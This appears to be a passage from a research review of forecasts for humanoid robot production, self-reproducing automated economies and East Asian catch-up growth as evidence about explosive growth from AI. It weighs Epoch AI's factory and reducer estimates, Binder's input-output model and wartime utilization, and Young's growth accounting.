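Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space robots would need using RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American robot maker Agility. It makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume it will reach 60 percent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles for car plants. At 0.09 robots per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

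The assumed density is at least 12 times what RoboFab achieves now. Agility and its American rival Figure AI each shipped only about 150 robots in a year, according to a prospectus from the Chinese robot maker Unitree cited in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Low output may reflect a lack of orders more than a problem with the factory, and the similar figure for car plants makes the assumption more believable. But nobody has run a humanoid factory at that density.

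The same figures cast doubt on Todd's estimate, based on weight, that half of the world's car production could be converted to make about 840 million robots a year. If a robot needs about as much factory space as a car, half of the world's car plants would make only about 40 million a year. Robots are much smaller than cars, so better layouts might fit more production into the same space, but they also have many small joints to assemble and test. Which estimate is closer depends on whether material or assembly would limit production, and the weight comparison accounts only for material.

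Workers are unlikely to be the main constraint. Denain and Rivière estimate that the 20 plants would need about 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. Most would not need advanced skills, and companies could train them while the plants were being built. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at its ratio of workers to robots the 20 plants would need nearly 800,000, but Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer workers per robot. Even 800,000 would be manageable for the world's manufacturers, though it would make the robots more expensive.

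### Reducers and other parts

Most robot parts would not limit production. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Screws, torque sensors and motors would become scarce only when humanoid production reached the millions.

The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin quickly but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids the present supply would allow:

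| Type of reducer | World output per year | Used in each humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | About 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The limit is therefore about 500,000 humanoids a year, or 30 times the 2025 output. This assumes that robot makers could buy every suitable reducer in the world, so the practical limit is lower.

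Denain and Rivière expect the supply of reducers to grow. Reducers must be precise to within micrometers, but making them is far less demanding than making computer chips and does not require clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accept lower profits than their Japanese competitors. On current plans, output would double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for about 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

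That last step is a judgment about another production ramp. If reducer output grew 10- to 30-fold over three years, it would multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, roughly as fast as American fighter production during the war. Counting parts identifies which supplier would have to expand, but not how quickly it would do so.

More dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. These calculations are for a low- to mid-range robot without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If most manufacturers followed Tesla, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and the limit after a shock would fall to between 1.7 and 5 million humanoids a year.

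Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light manufacturing, where they expect the earliest demand, do not need such hands. Better software can also make up for simple hardware. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers. But Denain and Rivière assumed at the start that robots could do most of the manual work people do. Robots with simple hands might not be able to, in which case demand might rise by less than they imagine.

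Humanoids and quadrupeds would also compete for the same reducers. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for 2030 is 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year, alongside 5 to 10 million humanoids. Their figures imply that each quadruped uses four planetary reducers. Making 15 million quadrupeds and 10 million humanoids would take 120 million planetary reducers a year, which is 40 times the present supply and more than the 30-fold increase they consider plausible. Manufacturers could reach the low ends of both ranges together, but not the high ends.

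### Two estimates for 2030

The count of factories and parts gives fewer humanoids than the wartime cases do:

| Basis of the estimate | Humanoids made per year by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Wartime cases | 10 to 30 million |
| Factories and parts: clearly achievable | 1.5 to 3 million |
| Factories and parts: plausible | 5 to 10 million |
| Factories and parts: only if things go unusually well | More than 15 million |

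Denain and Rivière call the second estimate "a bit lower". The plausible range overlaps the wartime range only at 10 million, and its midpoint is less than half the wartime midpoint.

Timing explains most of the gap between the two methods. Epoch AI expects manufacturers to spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed production. If humanoid output followed its existing trend in 2028 and the wartime acceleration began only in 2029, the first method would give about 6 to 15 million a year, close to the second. Drone production would speed up sooner because it depends less on purpose-built factories. An output of 100 to 200 million drones a year seems achievable, and 300 to 500 million seems ambitious but physically possible.

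Both estimates are far above ordinary market forecasts. JPMorgan expects American manufacturers to make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids a year by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*), which implies a doubling time of more than two years after 2030. However, that forecast covers only the United States, and most of the recent growth has been in China.

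Denain and Rivière's estimates are also well below the scenarios that assume superintelligent management. *AI 2027* has production reaching 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028, slightly more than Denain and Rivière find plausible two years later. A billion a year is about 100 times what they find plausible for that date.

### Why robots might scale faster or slower

Denain and Rivière give reasons on both sides. Robots that could replace a large share of manual labor would be worth far more than any product in their table, so companies could raise more capital and would have stronger reasons to clear each bottleneck. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, while a peacetime robot company would have to outbid car makers for plants and parts. In 1941, American car makers kept building cars while sales were good.

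The choice of cases may also make robot growth look faster. All six are products that governments badly wanted and manufacturers succeeded in making in larger numbers. In their notes, Denain and Rivière consider more distant comparisons, including satellites, weight-loss drugs and goods that ran short during the Covid-19 pandemic, but they did not use them for the range of 1.4 to 2.2.

Denain and Rivière expect capable humanoids to shorten the timeline by speeding up factory construction and parts production, and by generating data for training better robots. This would begin to matter only after the first few waves of production, when enough robots were at work, so it would change their figures for 2030 less than those for later years. They also make no allowance for superintelligent AI directing the work. *AI 2027* assumes that such AI would make conversion about five times faster than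 in the war, but the six cases can't test that assumption because people managed all of them.

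## Would wartime conversion and round-the-clock running speed up a self-reproducing economy?

In his 2026 series on the industrial explosion, Damon Binder estimates that running existing equipment as hard as in a national emergency could shorten the first doubling of energy output from 4.3 years to 2.4, while reusing existing capital would save at most a few months. He uses US national accounts, which record what each industry buys and what equipment it owns, to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could copy itself. He does not extrapolate from wartime production or any other past boom.

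### Input-output tables and the war

The calculation starts from an input-output table, which lists what every industry buys from every other industry in a year. The economist Wassily Leontief built the first such tables for the United States in the 1930s. *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli, 2001) reprints part of the table for 1929, when American car makers bought $548 million of iron and steel products and made $5,454 million of cars. Each dollar of cars therefore took about 10 cents of iron and steel. The table also lists what steelmakers bought, so an economist can trace an order for cars back through all the suppliers.

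In 1941 the Bureau of Labor Statistics hired Leontief to study what would happen to the economy when war orders stopped. The War Production Board, which had ended car production in 1942, asked the Bureau in 1944 to forecast employment after the war. The Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, used a similar input-output table for Germany to guide its efforts to cripple the German economy.

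In 1945 the Bureau predicted that the country might need more steel capacity after the war, when many people expected a surplus. Binder credits Leontief with projecting 1950 steel requirements to within a couple of percentage points, and says military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize. The steel forecast is encouraging, but it covered five years in an economy that still ran on human workers, and a fully automated economy would be much less like the one the data came from.

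Defense Department money for this research ran out in 1953, and the Bureau's work stopped the next year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020) explains in a history of its own work that many politicians distrusted the method because the Soviet Union used it for planning. The government revived the research a few years later.

### A two-industry example

A bakery needs more flour to make more bread, but it may not need more ovens. Kohli uses this example to explain why the Bureau separated equipment from materials in its table for 1939. Binder's calculation depends on the same distinction, because a factory can often make more by running its existing equipment for longer.

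In an invented economy with two industries, machinery and electricity, machines are the only capital. Making $1 of machinery a year takes 25 cents of electricity and $1 worth of installed machines. Making $1 of electricity a year takes sunlight and $4 worth of installed machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If this economy makes $100 of machinery a year, it needs $25 of electricity. The machinery factories hold $100 of machines and the power stations hold another $100. Each year, $20 of the new machines replace worn-out ones and the other $80 add to the stock. The capital stock of $200 therefore grows at 80/200, or 0.4 a year, and doubles in about 21 months.

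The general equation has the same parts:

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here x lists every industry's output, A holds the materials used up per dollar of output, D holds the capital that wears out, and B holds the capital each industry must own. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

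Longer working hours reduce B. If the machines in the example ran twice as long, $100 of them would do the work of $200. Replacing worn-out machines would take $10 a year, so growth would rise to 90/100, or 0.9 a year, and the economy would double in about nine months. If the longer hours also made the machines wear out twice as fast, growth would still reach 0.8 a year.

### The results for the United States

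Binder applies this equation to 398 American industries, using figures from 2017, and adds two more industries to make the robots and supply the computing that replace workers. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives the growth rate as each complication is added:

| Included in the calculation | Growth per year, current use of plants | Growth per year, emergency utilization | Doubling time, emergency utilization |
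|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

The headline growth rate of 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years, assumes that people reinvest everything. The last row instead uses a standard economic model of how people choose between consuming now and investing for later. This nearly doubles the doubling time, so how much people save matters more than any of the physical complications in the rows above.

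The lags in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A factory that takes a year to build has an average lag of about six months, because its owners commit some of the materials at the start and some just before it opens. Binder thinks round-the-clock robot crews could build one in three to six months, which is close to the best current practice.

Energy is a weaker point in the headline estimate. The third row assumes that mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital, which Binder means to cover the switch from fossil fuels to renewable power as well as poorer ores. But in a separate calculation, a solar-powered economy with four hours of battery storage would grow at only 0.45 a year before any construction lag, and a nuclear-powered one at 0.50, both well below 0.70. If lags slowed the nuclear-powered economy by the same proportion as in the table,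 it would double in about 20 months.

The choice of country matters less. In a simpler model with 45 industries, 16 rich countries had an average rate of 0.54 a year with free labor, the same as the United States. Germany was slowest at 0.39. Binder left out Ireland, because multinational companies inflate its measured output by shifting profits there, and the United Kingdom, because its capital figures looked unreliable.

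### What emergency utilization measures

The wartime element in these figures comes from a survey. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*, about 7,500 factories and publishers report what they produced, what they could produce at full capacity, and what they could produce in a national emergency. The Defense Logistics Agency helps sponsor the survey, and the Defense Department uses the answers to judge whether industry could meet demand in an emergency.

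The emergency figure is therefore an estimate by people who run factories today, not a measure of what factories achieved in the 1940s, when shortages often made them stop and restart production. The Census Bureau accepts careful estimates where a plant has no exact records. Managers know their own machines well but have less reason to know whether their suppliers could also run at full speed.

Most of the gain comes from using plants more fully during their existing shifts. With robots and computing included, growth rises from 0.56 a year to 0.72 if every plant reaches full production on those shifts, and to 0.79 if plants move to round-the-clock emergency running. Longer hours account for less than a third of the increase. The rest comes from using idle machines, and a peacetime boom with enough orders and materials might bring many of them back into use.

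An economy run by robots could grow faster than the emergency rate. If every plant ran 168 hours a week with no downtime, the growth rate would be 1.26 a year, or 0.95 after the same allowances for fuel, mining and lags. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between emergency and nonstop operation, because robots could change tools and repair machines faster than human crews, but equipment would still have to cool. At emergency utilization, extra wear would lower the growth rate by only about 0.025 a year if all capital wore out in proportion to its output.

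For sectors the survey doesn't cover, Binder uses other official data, which put the effective working week at 140 hours for utilities, 46 for mining and 40 for construction. Power stations can't run much longer, but construction sites could operate for several times as many hours, so much of the gain in energy output probably comes from building power stations faster.

### Starting from today's economy

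The rates above are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The present US economy produces too many services and consumer goods and too little machinery. In the invented economy, if $150 of the machines were in factories and $50 were in power stations, it would have only enough electricity to make $50 of machinery a year instead of $100. Most of the factory equipment would stand idle until the economy built more power stations.

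*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026) models this transition with 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides which industries to expand, subject to the equipment and materials available each year. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, because everything needs energy and no other industry essential to growth expands as slowly. These times leave out construction lags:

| Energy output | Current use of plants | Emergency utilization |
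|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Emergency utilization shortens the first doubling by almost two years. It shortens later doublings by less, because by then the economy has built most of the machinery industry it lacked at the start.

Construction lags and saving change the times considerably. With emergency utilization throughout, the first doubling of energy output takes:

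| Share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond today's consumption | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30 percent | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

A half-year lag offsets nearly all the time saved by emergency running. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. Even at that pace, energy output would grow about twice as fast as American electricity demand did during the war.

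Investing more than about 70 percent of output would not help, because the industries that make machines and buildings could not expand any faster. Starting small would not cause much delay. In a simpler model, investors put 13 percent of national output into an automated sector, which matches the rest of the economy in about five years. With only 0.1 percent, it would take about twelve years.

### Why reusing existing capital saves so little

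The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings, machines and other fixed assets, and converting some of them might be faster than building new ones. Binder tests this by letting the planner dismantle any industry's capital and use the parts elsewhere. A car plant might supply a building for a robot factory. The planner recovers only a fraction of the converted capital's value.

Even at an unrealistically high recovery rate, energy output doubles only a few months sooner. Most existing capital is already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

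A simple formula helps to explain why one-time gains are small in a fast-growing economy:

time saved = ln(1 + f) / g

Here f is the converted capital as a fraction of the useful capital already in place. At Binder's headline rate of 0.59 a year, adding 10 percent to the useful capital saves two months, and adding 25 percent saves four and a half. Converting enough to double the useful capital would save 14 months, a full doubling time. Longer working hours help more because they raise the growth rate, g, which shortens every doubling.

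Binder's test may undervalue conversion because it appears to leave out construction lags, and avoiding those lags is the main advantage of using an existing building. On Denain and Rivière's estimates, conversion could bring the first American robot factories into use at least a year earlier, even if it added little to the total stock of capital.

### Would rationing change the result?

The planner must keep consumption at today's level, whereas the wartime government stopped car production and restricted many other consumer goods.

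Binder tried the closest equivalent by letting people put off buying durable goods. The effect was negligible, since these goods make up less than 2 percent of consumption in the model. A ban on cars would mainly free metal and manufacturing capacity, which don't limit how fast energy output doubles. Machinery and metal production double within months in the model even while people keep buying cars.

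Deeper rationing might do more. If households used less electricity, factories could use the power saved without waiting for new power stations. Apart from the test with durable goods, Binder's scenarios never let consumption of any product fall below today's level, so they do not show how much this would help. Much of the useful capital is unavailable because consumption is fixed, but cutting consumption would not make housing useful for producing steel.

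One industry can still change quickly. These are some of the shares of total output that Binder calculates for today's economy and for one growing at its maximum rate:

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7 percent | 19.5 percent |
| Machinery | 1.1 percent | 17.1 percent |
| Primary metals | 0.6 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8 percent | 6.2 percent |
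| Robots | Not counted | 1.4 percent |
| Data centers | Not counted | 0.5 percent |

The shares are only a rough guide because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal. Converting car plants would help make robots, but robots are a small part of what an automated economy has to produce. The vehicle industry would also need to be a larger share of that economy than it is of today's, so a planner who converted most car plants might soon have to replace them. A wartime government could multiply tank production because tanks took a small share of the country's electricity and machine tools, whereas doubling the whole economy means doubling the supply of electricity and machine tools too.

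### The production methods of 1947

The calculations so far assume that factories keep using the methods of 2017. In the third part of the series, Binder applies the same equation to older tables and finds that the economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's if its labor had been free.

Since then, manufacturers have replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but usually takes more capital per ton of steel or other product. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 mill employs fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but the older mill needs much less machinery. When robots can supply labor cheaply, the older mill may be the better choice.

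The 1947 economy had no robots or modern computers, so nobody could rebuild all of it. Binder instead found 97 industries whose products were similar enough to compare across the years, and had a computer choose the cheapest method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. For heavy industry, it mostly chose methods from the earliest years. The growth rate reached 1.12 a year, a doubling time of about seven months, when the computer's choices were limited to goods that Binder could compare in physical units, such as tons, and companies no longer paid for offices and other things that only human workers need. This figure allows for construction lags, assuming AI has shortened them.

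Adding less certain comparisons, better management and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner raised the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling times of four to eight months. Modern methods also fall within this range. They reached 1.28 to 1.41 a year, a doubling time of about six months, when Binder combined the other changes with a shift from machinery to cheap robot labor. But that shift depends on how easily companies can substitute labor for capital when labor becomes vastly cheaper, and studies of small wage changes are a poor guide to that. The old tables have the advantage of describing methods that people actually used.

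These estimates may still exaggerate the gain. Binder assumes that plants in every year could increase output by the same proportions as plants in 2017. If factories in 1947 were already running closer to capacity, this assumption counts part of their advantage twice. The records of private capital may also omit war plants that the government still owned, which would make the economy appear to need less equipment than it did. Neither problem would affect the steel-mill argument, but both could change the size of the gain.

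The Air Force helped pay for the 1947 table as part of its planning for industrial mobilization. But the table describes an economy that had returned to making civilian goods, rather than wartime production.

### The check against Epoch AI's robot figures

Binder compares the transition model with Epoch AI's estimates for robots. With emergency utilization, the model's robot count passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Epoch AI estimates 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 after a surge in demand, and a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for established types of robot. Binder concludes that the model's early growth is "not manifestly insane".

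Binder's 20 million is the total stock of robots, while Epoch AI's figures are annual output. If output rose steadily from 200,000 robots a year to between 5 and 15 million in three years, manufacturers would make about 7 to 19 million robots in that time. Binder's model reaches roughly the same range a year later.

This agreement is useful because Denain and Rivière counted factories and parts, while Binder worked from national accounts. It suggests that manufacturers could probably make the early robots on about the schedule the model requires.

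The similarity between the doubling times is less informative, because they describe different processes and could be close by coincidence. Epoch AI's 10 to 16 months is for a production ramp, while Binder's one year is for robots in an economy where the power stations, mines and mills are doubling too.

The check is also limited because it covers robot production, an easy part of the forecast. Binder finds that robots would not be a significant constraint compared with energy and raw materials, so evidence that manufacturers can make enough robots does little to confirm that energy output could double in four years.

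### Objections to the calculation

The tables record purchases in dollars at 2017 prices. An industrial explosion would change those prices enormously, but the growth rate depends on the physical quantities that the prices are used to record. If the price of electricity doubled in the two-industry example, the machinery makers would spend $50 on electricity instead of $25, but each power station would also earn twice as much from the same machines. The economy would still have $200 of machines and add $80 a year.

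Prices cause more trouble when one entry combines different goods. A table that groups cheap and expensive machinery together can't show that a growing economy needs mostly one of them. Binder's comparisons suggest that such averaging lowers the estimate. With emergency utilization, the rate is 0.79 a year for 398 industries and 0.71 for 71. Averaging could also hide a shortage. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* thought that factories for advanced chips might be hard to double every year, however much investors spent. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that a larger industry could make up for long delays, but accepted that the model might miss a bottleneck inside a broader category.

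No one has run an economy without workers, so the cost of replacing them is a guess. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot body and enough computing to match a human brain. If both the robots and the computing cost ten times as much, growth at emergency utilization falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. Binder's August essay calls the effect of a tenfold increase insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Even at the higher costs, though, the economy would double far faster than today's.

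A larger question is whether automation would be complete. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that tasks not yet automated act as weak links, restraining growth even when machines improve quickly elsewhere. Binder thinks forecasts of slow growth are in effect predictions that full automation will not happen, and considers that a question more about technology than economics. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to assume full automation. The growth that Binder calculates would slow if mines or power stations still needed scarce human workers, but not if doctors and singers were still human, because factories do not depend on them.

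Vasco Grilo, who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on a discussion forum in September 2026, thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. This is fair for the self-reproduction rate, which is a maximum growth rate. Binder relies on competition to argue that anyone would grow that fast. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

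Military rivalry could push countries toward high investment and emergency utilization, but it would also divert output to weapons. In Binder's equation, a shell or tank has the same effect as a consumer good, since neither helps build the next factory. If an automated economy at emergency utilization put 40 percent of its investable output into weapons, roughly the share of American manufacturing that went into munitions in 1944, its growth would fall from 0.79 to about 0.47 a year. It would then grow more slowly than a peacetime economy that used its plants as companies do now and reinvested everything.

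## What has East Asian catch-up growth been used to show?

East Asia provides the main examples of how fast a whole economy can grow. Output in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan doubled every eight to ten years from the mid-1960s to about 1990. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, which doubles output in a little over seven years. Writers on AI cite this record mainly to argue that the world economy could grow by 20 or 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output would double in 2.6 years.

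### Growth rates and doubling times

*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) uses national accounts and census records to measure growth in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives approximate growth rates for China.

| Economy | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time of annual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1966–91 | 7.3 percent | 9.5 years |
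| Singapore | 1966–90 | 8.5 percent | 8.2 years |
| South Korea | 1966–90 | 8.5 percent | 8.2 years |
| Taiwan | 1966–90 | 8.6 percent | 8.1 years |
| China | Sustained | About 10 percent | 7.3 years |
| Singapore | 1966–70 | 12.5 percent | 5.5 years |
| China | Peak | About 15 percent | 5 years, if it had lasted |
| South Korea, excluding farming | 1966–70 | 14.4 percent | 4.8 years |

Young reports continuously compounded growth rates, which are slightly lower than ordinary annual ones. South Korea's 14.4 percent equals 15.5 percent in ordinary terms, about the same as China's peak.

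South Korea's growth outside farming fell from its peak to 9.6 percent a year in the early 1970s. Manufacturing grew faster than the rest of the economy, averaging 14.1 percent a year from 1966 to 1990, so its output doubled about every five years.

### Added workers and machines

Economists disagree about why these countries grew so quickly, and the reason affects what their growth implies for AI. Young used growth accounting, the method Field applied to wartime manufacturing, but estimated capital's share of income separately for each economy. Labor growth includes gains in education and experience as well as hours worked. The table shows how many percentage points each source added to annual growth.

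| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labor | From productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, excluding farming | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, excluding farming | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Capital and labor together account for about two-thirds of Hong Kong's growth, four-fifths of Taiwan's, 85 percent of South Korea's and all of Singapore's.

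Birth rates fell and more women took jobs, so the share of Singapore's population that worked rose from 27 percent in 1966 to 51 percent in 1990. The share of South Korean workers with at least some secondary schooling rose from 27 to 75 percent over the same period. In South Korea and Taiwan, many people also left farms for factories and offices. Singapore's investment rose from 11 percent of its output in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984.

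Most of these changes can happen only once. If the share of Singapore's population that works rose by the same proportion again, almost everyone would have a job, including children and the very old. Young suggests that the rise in East Asian living standards came mainly from "one-shot increases in output" of this kind.

In the figures Young collected for comparison, Japan's productivity grew by an average of 4.1 percent a year between 1952 and 1973, much faster than in any of the four smaller economies. Productivity in Germany and Italy also grew faster than in those four over similar periods.

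Park and Lau (2015) describe a long dispute over such results. Accumulationists, including Young, attribute most of the growth to capital. Their opponents attribute it to the assimilation of technology, helped by government intervention and export promotion. Crafts (1999) reviewed the research in *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis* and reached a conclusion closer to Young's, finding unusually fast accumulation and somewhat disappointing productivity growth.

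Some of the disagreement is about data. An earlier study by Dollar and Sokoloff estimated that productivity in South Korean manufacturing grew 6.1 percent a year from 1963 to 1979, while Young estimates 2.9 percent a year for 1966 to 1990. Young traces most of the difference to the earlier study's output figures, which grew 3.5 percentage points a year faster than those in the national accounts.

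Young's method has its own weakness in assuming competitive markets, where capital's share of income reflects what capital contributes to output. Replacing Singapore's share of 53 percent with 35 percent, the default in GATE, would raise its estimated productivity growth from −0.3 percent a year to 0.8 percent. That is still low, so Young's conclusion about Singapore does not depend on the exact share.

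Capital and technology are harder to separate when new machines bring new methods with them. Growth accounting may attribute the gain from an imported loom to capital even if most of it came from learning a better way to weave. If the assimilation camp is right, companies had to learn to use new machines, not just add them. That learning matters less for robots that build copies of factories they can already run.

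### Growth without new ideas

Young's result is encouraging for people who expect AI to cause very fast growth. If South Korea grew mainly by adding workers and machines, an economy that could manufacture its workers might grow quickly without waiting for new inventions.

Erdil and Besiroglu come closest to making this argument, though they use a model and do not cite Young in the main text of their review. In the model, technology stands still and people invest their savings in both machines and digital workers. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year, which the review calls explosive, if

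c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output saved. From chip prices and an estimate of how much computation the brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000. People would then have to save only 20 percent of output. Savers in Japan, China and Singapore have done considerably better than that, so East Asia serves here as evidence about saving, not about growth.

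In the same equation, growth is proportional to the saving rate, so output would double every year if people saved about half of it. Singapore's peak investment rate was close to that. But the model assumes that machines and chips wear out slowly. If they wore out at 30 percent a year, the required saving rate would be about two-thirds, a larger share than Singapore ever invested.

The cost estimate is also uncertain. It covers computing and electricity but not robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, but they expected chips to become much cheaper before AI could replace human workers.

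Some forecasts use China's growth to answer the objection that factories and other physical capital can't accumulate fast enough. China's output grew by about 15 percent a year at its fastest, so 30 percent growth would only require doubling that rate, and AI could help build the capital.

South Korea is a better precedent than China because the objection is about capital, and the Chinese rates are for output. In Young's figures, capital in South Korean mining, utilities and construction grew by 30 percent a year between 1966 and 1970. Companies can therefore install equipment at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu's argument requires, at least for four years and from a low base. However, output in those industries grew by only 19 percent a year, and their productivity fell.

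Besiroglu used the precedent more cautiously in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy. They discussed whether advanced AI would raise growth at least tenfold, to about 20 percent a year, for a decade or more. Besiroglu thought this 65 percent likely, and Clancy 10 to 20 percent. Besiroglu argued that double-digit growth in East Asia "helps rule out very low priors", meaning that nobody should start by assuming such an acceleration is almost impossible.

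Clancy agreed that East Asia's catch-up growth was a reason to assign some probability to faster growth, but he pointed out that economists do not usually attribute it to a sudden influx of intelligence. This is a good objection to the view that AI will speed up growth mainly through invention. It is a weaker objection to Erdil and Besiroglu's model, in which AI adds workers, as East Asian economies did when more people took jobs.

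### Thirty percent and one hundred percent

Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote Forethought's note, used East Asian growth on both sides of the argument in a 2021 report on explosive growth for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He first considered the objection that 30 percent growth is far outside experience, since even China never sustained more than 10 percent. He replied that world growth had also exceeded all earlier rates in 1400, at 0.3 percent, and in 1900, at 3 percent.

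Davidson then used the Chinese example to argue that explosive growth is possible, against critics who expect regulation, mining or slow experiments to limit how fast any human economy can grow. Since large economies have already reached 10 percent through catch-up growth, he wrote, "explosive growth would only be 3X as fast". He put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth at below 50 percent.

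In Davidson's argument, unlike in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth comes mainly from new ideas. He gave about 80 percent weight to theories in which research drives growth, and less to theories based on accumulation. He expected AI to restore a feedback loop in which more output pays for more researchers, who then raise output further.

His comparison with China supports 30 percent growth much better than it supports a one-year doubling. An economy growing at 30 percent doubles 2.8 times as fast as one growing at 10 percent. Doubling every year is more than seven times as fast as growth at 10 percent would allow, and five times as fast as China's peak rate of 15 percent would allow.

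Singapore's growth averaged more than 13 percent a year in ordinary terms from 1966 to 1970, which contradicts one version of the objection in the Open Philanthropy report, that no country has ever grown faster than 10 percent. Even so, the fastest economies took about five years to double.

Davidson is right that a lack of precedent does not make faster growth impossible, but his reply offers little support for any particular speed. By his figures, world growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, then more than 150 years to reach 3 percent. Those increases show that growth can rise far above its past range, but not that it could reach 100 percent within a few years of full automation.

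Other writers cite East Asia only to give a sense of scale. For example, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, compare growth of 12 percent in one GATE scenario with the region's peak rates.

### Would automation remove the limits?

East Asian countries needed decades to educate workers, move them off farms and build up savings. An automated economy could copy trained AI systems and manufacture robots instead, so it might grow much faster than South Korea or China did.

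Patel raised this comparison in a 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, asking whether China's growth was in principle the same as what they expected from AI. Erdil said the biggest difference was that China accumulated a great deal of capital without a huge increase in its labor force. Besiroglu emphasized that AI would increase both at once. Erdil still thought China in the late 1990s and 2000s was a reasonable picture of very fast growth, though China grew more slowly than they forecast for AI.

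Young's figures for South Korea give a rough idea of how much the shortage of labor mattered. From 1966 to 1990, capital outside farming grew by 13.7 percent a year while labor, adjusted for skills, grew by 6.4 percent. Because workers did not keep up with machines, output per unit of capital fell by 3.3 percent a year. If labor had grown as fast as capital, output would have grown at the rate of capital plus productivity:

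| Period | Actual doubling time of annual output | If labor had kept up with capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–90 | 6.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 1966–70 | 4.8 years | 3.3 years |

In either period, ending the labor shortage shortens the doubling time by about a third. These estimates may understate growth, because the added output would have allowed more investment in machines. But they also leave out the resources needed to make the additional workers.

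Higher saving would make a larger difference. In the 1980s Singapore invested about 40 percent of its output, and its capital grew by 9.1 percent a year. If 5 percent of that capital wore out each year, gross investment equaled about 14 percent of the capital stock. Investing all output would have raised this to 35 percent, or 30 percent after wear. With enough workers to run the new machines, capital and output would both have grown at that 30 percent rate, doubling in about 2.3 years.

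Singapore would also have needed about twice as much output from each unit of capital to double its economy in one year. Binder's estimate of the doubling time is close to one year partly because it assumes that the economy shifts toward machinery and construction and that plants run for longer. The East Asian record doesn't test those changes, because these countries were also building homes and expanding services for their people.

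Faster schooling would have helped much less than adding workers. Young estimates that better education raised labor input by about 1 percent a year in each of the four economies. In South Korea, this added only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. For this kind of growth, making more AI workers would matter more than not having to educate them.

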